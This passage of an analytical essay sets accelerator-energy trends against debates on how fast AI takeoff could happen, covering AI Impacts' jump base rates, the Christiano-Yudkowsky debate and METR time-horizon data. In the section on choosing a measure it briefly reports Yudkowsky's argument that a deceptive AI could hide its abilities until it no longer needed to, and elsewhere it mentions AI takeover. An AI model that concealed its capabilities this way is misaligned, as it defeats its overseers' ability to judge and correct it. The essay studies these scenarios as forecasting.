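with an accuracy of around 30%. Here energy means the collision energy, and length includes the tunnels of the smaller accelerators that feed the main ring. For the LHC, with 40 km of tunnel, 14 TeV and 150 MW, the parts come to about 4, 7.5 and 2.5, or $14 billion if CERN had started from nothing. CERN's own figure for the project was 6.5 billion Swiss francs, but European accounts leave out much that American ones include, such as research, management and contingency funds, and CERN already had many of the tunnels and smaller accelerators.

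Because of the square roots, each TeV costs less as machines grow, but the saving is too small to sustain the old trend. On that trend, collision energy would rise tenfold about every eleven years. If length and power also rose tenfold, the cost of the leading machine would triple each time. Shiltsev estimated in 2012 that the world spent about $3 billion a year on particle physics, and argued that rapid growth in the field's funding had ended in the 1990s. He took $10 billion as roughly the most the world could afford for one machine.

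Palmer and Gallardo credited about half of the earlier growth to higher spending, but the loss of that contribution doesn't explain the whole slowdown. On that split, new ideas alone would have raised equivalent beam energy tenfold every twelve and a half years, but since 1988 a tenfold rise has taken about nineteen years. The LHC was a major engineering achievement, but it didn't introduce a new way of reaching high energy comparable to phase stability or colliding beams.

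Electron machines ran into a physical limit sooner. A charged particle on a curved path gives off light, called synchrotron radiation, and for an electron the loss per lap is

ΔE (keV) = 88.5 × E⁴ / ρ

with E in GeV and ρ in metres. Doubling the energy in the same ring multiplies the loss by 16. At LEP's highest energy, 104.5 GeV per beam, each electron lost about 3% of its energy on every lap and the machine had to put it back. Shiltsev and Zimmermann consider circular electron colliders impractical above a collision energy of about 500 GeV. A straight accelerator avoids the bends, but its particles pass through each accelerating section only once, so it has to be very long.

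Protons radiate about ten trillion times less than electrons of the same energy in the same ring, but the LHC still has to remove about 7 kW of radiated heat from inside magnets that operate at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. Shiltsev thinks radiation rules out circular proton machines beyond 100 TeV. *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders* (Bai, Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2022) puts the outer physical limit at about 10,000 TeV for a ring of 10 km radius. The 100 TeV limit reflects how much radiated power a laboratory could tolerate, while the 10,000 TeV limit is closer to what physics allows. The paper concludes that the present obstacles are engineering and what society will support. It puts the LHC's electricity use at 0.6 terawatt-hours a year, and its comparison implies around five times as much for the LHC's proposed successor.

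Trained accelerator staff are also scarce. Shiltsev cites a plan for a linear electron collider in Japan that would need an average of 1,600 of them over eight years. He estimates that there are 4,000 to 4,500 worldwide, including technicians.

Part of the slowdown was also deliberate. Many laboratories stopped pursuing record energies and built electron "factories", which produce huge numbers of collisions at lower energies to study rare processes. A chart of energy doesn't show this progress, or the increase in the Tevatron's luminosity to 430 times its original design value. Palmer and Gallardo estimate that ten times the luminosity roughly doubles a proton collider's useful energy, because rare collisions between the most energetic quarks and gluons become frequent enough to study.

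### What CERN plans to build

CERN is rebuilding the LHC, as its director-general Mark Thomson described in a 2026 talk at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW). The aim is to collect about ten times as much collision data. CERN also plans to raise the energy to the 14 TeV originally planned, but at the pre-1988 rate of progress, an increase of that size would have taken less than two months.

The proposed successor is the Future Circular Collider, in a new tunnel about 91 km long. Its first stage would collide electrons and positrons at up to 366 GeV, mainly to study the Higgs boson precisely, and would not set an energy record. A proton collider could follow in the same tunnel. Shiltsev and Zimmermann list it at 85 TeV, with 14-tesla magnets that still need development. Technical work continues, and CERN's *Positrons pass test for the Future Circular Collider* reports one successful test.

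CERN does not yet have the money to build the LHC's successor. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, describes the science as settled but not the funding. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, calls construction far from guaranteed. In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about 16 billion euros and expected difficult negotiations.

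An 85 TeV machine would equal nine years of progress at the rate before 1988. On a single exponential from 1930, which includes the slow decades, it would equal twelve years, and it would have had to open by 2024 to count as a jump. A researcher who instead treated 1988 as the start of a new, slower trend would count it as 31 years of progress, and as a jump if it opened before about 2043. Even that date looks hard to meet, because an electron collider is due to use the tunnel first.

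China has a similar plan for a 100 km ring that would collide protons at 125 TeV in its later stage. Other physicists want to collide muons, which are about 207 times heavier than electrons and radiate about two billion times less at the same energy in the same ring. Muons decay in about two millionths of a second at rest, so a machine would have to produce, cool and accelerate them very quickly. A 10 to 14 TeV muon collider would at best match the LHC in centre-of-mass energy, but it could search for new particles about as well as a 100 TeV proton machine because a muon brings its full energy to the collision.

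The most radical proposal is to accelerate particles on waves in a plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions. Plasmas can sustain accelerating fields about a thousand times stronger than ordinary metal cavities can, and experimenters have given electrons 10 GeV of energy in 10 to 20 centimetres. Building a collider this way is difficult because the plasma that focuses electrons pushes positrons apart, and the beam has to pass through many stages without spreading. Shiltsev and Zimmermann estimate that plasma colliders would have luminosities orders of magnitude lower than conventional designs.

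## What a fast but smooth trend implies for AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Someone who predicts a "fast takeoff" may mean that one system will jump far ahead of the existing trend, that the trend will be very steep, or just that powerful AI will come soon. Any of these can happen without the others. Accelerator energies rose steeply, but AI Impacts found no jump ahead of the trend. A jump can also happen in a technology that has barely improved for decades.

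The usual definitions of takeoff speed measure different things. As AI Impacts summarises them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines speed by how long the takeoff lasts. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, looks at how growth accelerates, and calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could transform the world economy within a decade, and Bostrom would call it moderate.

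### Accelerators in the base rate

AI Impacts found jumps in 20 of 38 trends, and twelve of those 20 had at least one robust jump worth more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. On average, these large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but about 14% of its total progress. The 1.4% is the better guide to whether the next AI model will be a large jump. But a large jump passes more levels of ability than an ordinary step does, so the 14% is the better guide to whether AI will pass a given level, such as human ability, in a large jump.

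AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because its sample is tilted towards jumps. But in a 2021 discussion, *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Nuño Sempere objected that a base rate of 5% was far too low. He had gone through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind and judged, mostly from an encyclopedia article about each, that 12 had a big jump. He guessed that about four would count as large and robust under closer study.

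Removing the three accelerator measures barely changes the base rate of large, robust jumps, which rises from 12 of 38 trends (32%) to 12 of 35 (34%). Even this small change overstates the accelerator case's weight, since all three measures come from one chart. If the first proton collider counts as a small discontinuity in full centre-of-mass energy, the number of trends with a jump of any size rises from 20 to 21.

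The choice of comparison class matters more. AI Impacts found jumps in 13 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. It found jumps in only two of six trends that came closer to a product's whole purpose, and none of them were large. It also found no jump of more than ten years in two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and results in the image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. But it had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

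AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for a jump in AI progress and finds none convincing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level ability in every area.) One argument is that a developer who has built AGI can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that the copies usually replace something only slightly worse that was already running everywhere. Copying can amplify a jump, but something else has to start it.

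AI Impacts started from an "extremely low" base rate, so the arguments for sudden progress had to be stronger to overcome it. At the time, it had verified only about five discontinuities. By 2020 it had found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones, so the starting point should probably be higher. Grace (2018) was also less sure than the verdict sounds. She wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question expected a sudden takeoff. She also thought AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered that less likely.

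### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI progress would probably be continuous but very fast. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will have slightly worse AI before anyone has the full version, and the worse version will already change the world a great deal. He still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that takeoff will be abrupt.

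Yudkowsky thinks past technologies stop being a guide once AI does the research. He imagines minds that design computer chips and think a million times faster than we do, so that a year of thinking takes them 31 seconds. Human engineers took about 18 months to double transistor density, but he thinks it would be strange to expect these minds to take as long. The old trend depended on how much thinking people did, so a large change in the amount of thinking would change the trend.

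Christiano agrees that AI which builds better AI will lead to runaway growth, but he argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it. The mediocre one will speed research up a little, so progress accelerates without a sudden jump. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, but it grants that one which sped up enough would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

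Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about human evolution. Chimpanzee brains and human brains differ by about the same factor as monkey brains and chimpanzee brains, yet only the last step led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that intelligence has thresholds. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology, so it could leave easy gains unused for a long time, whereas AI companies look for anything that makes their products more useful. Yudkowsky agrees that deliberate work on general ability should change the curve, but he doubts that it guarantees a weaker version with most of the abilities and a tenth of the impact.

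Accelerators are limited evidence about AI takeoff, mainly because AI could speed up the research that improves it, whereas the Tevatron did not help anyone think faster about the LHC. Physicists also published their plans, waited years for money and then spent years building, so a machine that arrived a decade ahead of the trend would have surprised very few people in the field. AI developers can release new models a few months apart and test them privately first.

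By late 2026 there was some evidence of how far the feedback had gone. METR, which tests AI models, studied the developer Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which they convert into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

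These estimates are hard for outsiders to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. If the estimates are roughly right, they partly support both men. The mediocre self-improver came first, as Christiano predicted, and the speed of the trend now depends partly on AI, as Yudkowsky said it would.

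### Choosing the measure

Another objection is that someone can always find a smooth measure afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's version with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian who later plots the right quantity will see the same steady growth in both years. On this view, knowing that a trend will look smooth in hindsight does little to help people predict what they will notice, or when.

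This is a fair complaint about a single smooth chart, but a weaker one about AI Impacts' project as a whole, which looked for jumps in measures people had suggested and found them in more than half. The result also depends on the measure, even when no one has rigged the choice. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness.

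People can also commit to a measure in advance, as Christiano did with world output. Yudkowsky doubts that output would give much warning, because regulators could hold back useful products such as self-driving cars, and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. He has looked at narrower measures, such as how quickly a program learns Atari games. In late 2021, he and Christiano discussed EfficientZero, a system reported to learn the games from only 100,000 frames, which Yudkowsky thought would falsify Christiano's view for modern AI. A sudden gain in how quickly a program learns Atari could easily happen while world output rises smoothly, so each man could be right about his own measure.

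Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no good scale. A degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but AI capability has no such unit, so the claim that a model was a "big leap" has no firm basis.

### What ten years means on a steep trend

The most closely watched AI trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and their times set the difficulty. Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. Written out, with t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for how sharply success falls off:

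P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h this equals one half. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching 27 hours. METR's earlier estimate was seven months. AI Impacts' threshold of ten years translates into very different improvements on these trends:

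| Trend | Growth in one year | Gain worth ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator energy, tenfold every six years | 1.5-fold | 46-fold |
| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | 3.3-fold | about 145,000-fold |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | tenfold | about 10¹⁰-fold |

On the latest trend, the time horizon of AI models doubles 33 times in ten years. That multiplies it by about as much as equivalent beam energy rose between 1930 and 1988. To be ten years ahead of the trend, starting from 27 hours, a model would need a horizon of about 145 million years of full-time work, and a little more to make up for the time since the last record.

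Much smaller jumps would still be alarming. If the next model could do tasks that take a skilled person 13 years, that would be a thousandfold gain, or three years of progress, so it would not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' test. The jump might be hard to measure at all, because until the November update METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

The test is also poor at detecting acceleration. If progress suddenly runs k times faster than the previous rate and new records come every Δt years, each record is early by

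D = (k − 1) × Δt

If a new model set a record every two months, progress would have to become more than 61 times faster (k > 61) before any single model counted as ten years early. Progress could become fifty times faster, which most people would call an intelligence explosion, and every model would still count as continuous.

AI Impacts chose its ten-year threshold for trends that often run over centuries, and it makes sense for bridge building. For AI, it is probably more useful to compare the pace of progress with the time people need to respond. If a government takes two years to pass a law, a model that arrives two years early uses up all of that time, and so does a smooth trend that makes the same progress in two years.

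### Whether any model has run ahead

In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen good arguments for a leap because developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and had done several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then. The doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135, but he saw no very large jumps.

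The clearest candidate since then came in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after it and reached about 12 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, AI Impacts' formula gives

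D = 7 × log₂(12 / 5) − 2.5 ≈ 6 months

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the model was only two months early. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have been about two years early on the slower trend. Cotra decided in March that her forecast had been much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, though on a new and harder set of tasks.

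Anthropic's larger Mythos models may also have brought a jump in capability. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the capability scores from METR's study of Anthropic and suspected a substantial jump with the first Mythos model, followed by faster progress as Anthropic used it internally. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the scores well, while a jump alone does not. There are too few models, some of them unnamed, to tell how much of the gain was a jump.

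The evidence for a steeper trend is stronger. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months on the current trend.

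The length of tasks AI can do could double at a steady rate while their difficulty rises unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Squaring accelerator energies didn't change the size of a jump measured in years, but converting task length to difficulty does, because difficulty is nearly flat over part of the range.

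In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that the trend describes real work. He finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. At the current doubling time, a 41-fold gap would close in about 19 months. But Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones, so the gap may take much longer to close.

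### How smooth progress can cause a jump

A smooth trend in one measure can produce a jump in another. AI Impacts' records for crossing the Atlantic contain two examples. In 1919 a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight at an average of 106 knots, about 350 years ahead of the trend in speed. In 1957 a Soviet missile, the R-7, raised the speed record for delivering a weapon to about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead.

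Katja Grace explains both jumps by a threshold in range. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count in this record until they could fly the whole distance. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aircraft first crossed, in 1919, they were four times as fast as ships. Missiles were even less able to enter the record at a modest speed, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight and has to travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that the record would jump when they gained enough range.

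Accelerators crossed a milder threshold of this kind when the Bevatron's ordinary increase in energy made it possible to produce antiprotons. For AI, a plausible threshold is the point at which a system can do a whole job without a person. Until then, its speed is of limited use because it has to wait for someone to check its work or decide what to do next. Once it no longer has to wait, it can immediately do the whole job at full speed.

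AI Impacts has two replies. First, people can usually combine a new technology with the old one, which spreads the gains over time. Drivers used computers to navigate long before cars could drive themselves, for example, though travellers couldn't combine ships and aeroplanes this way in mid-ocean. Second, if crossing a threshold is very valuable, developers will spend heavily to cross it early, and the higher cost will offset much of the sudden gain. But AI Impacts concedes that some of a computer's abilities can't help a human partner, such as its reaction speed when a person is still steering the car.

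Judgement in research may be a threshold of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a lack of this judgement is why research still needs people, models' judgement could improve gradually while research speeds up abruptly, because the models would already be fast at coding.
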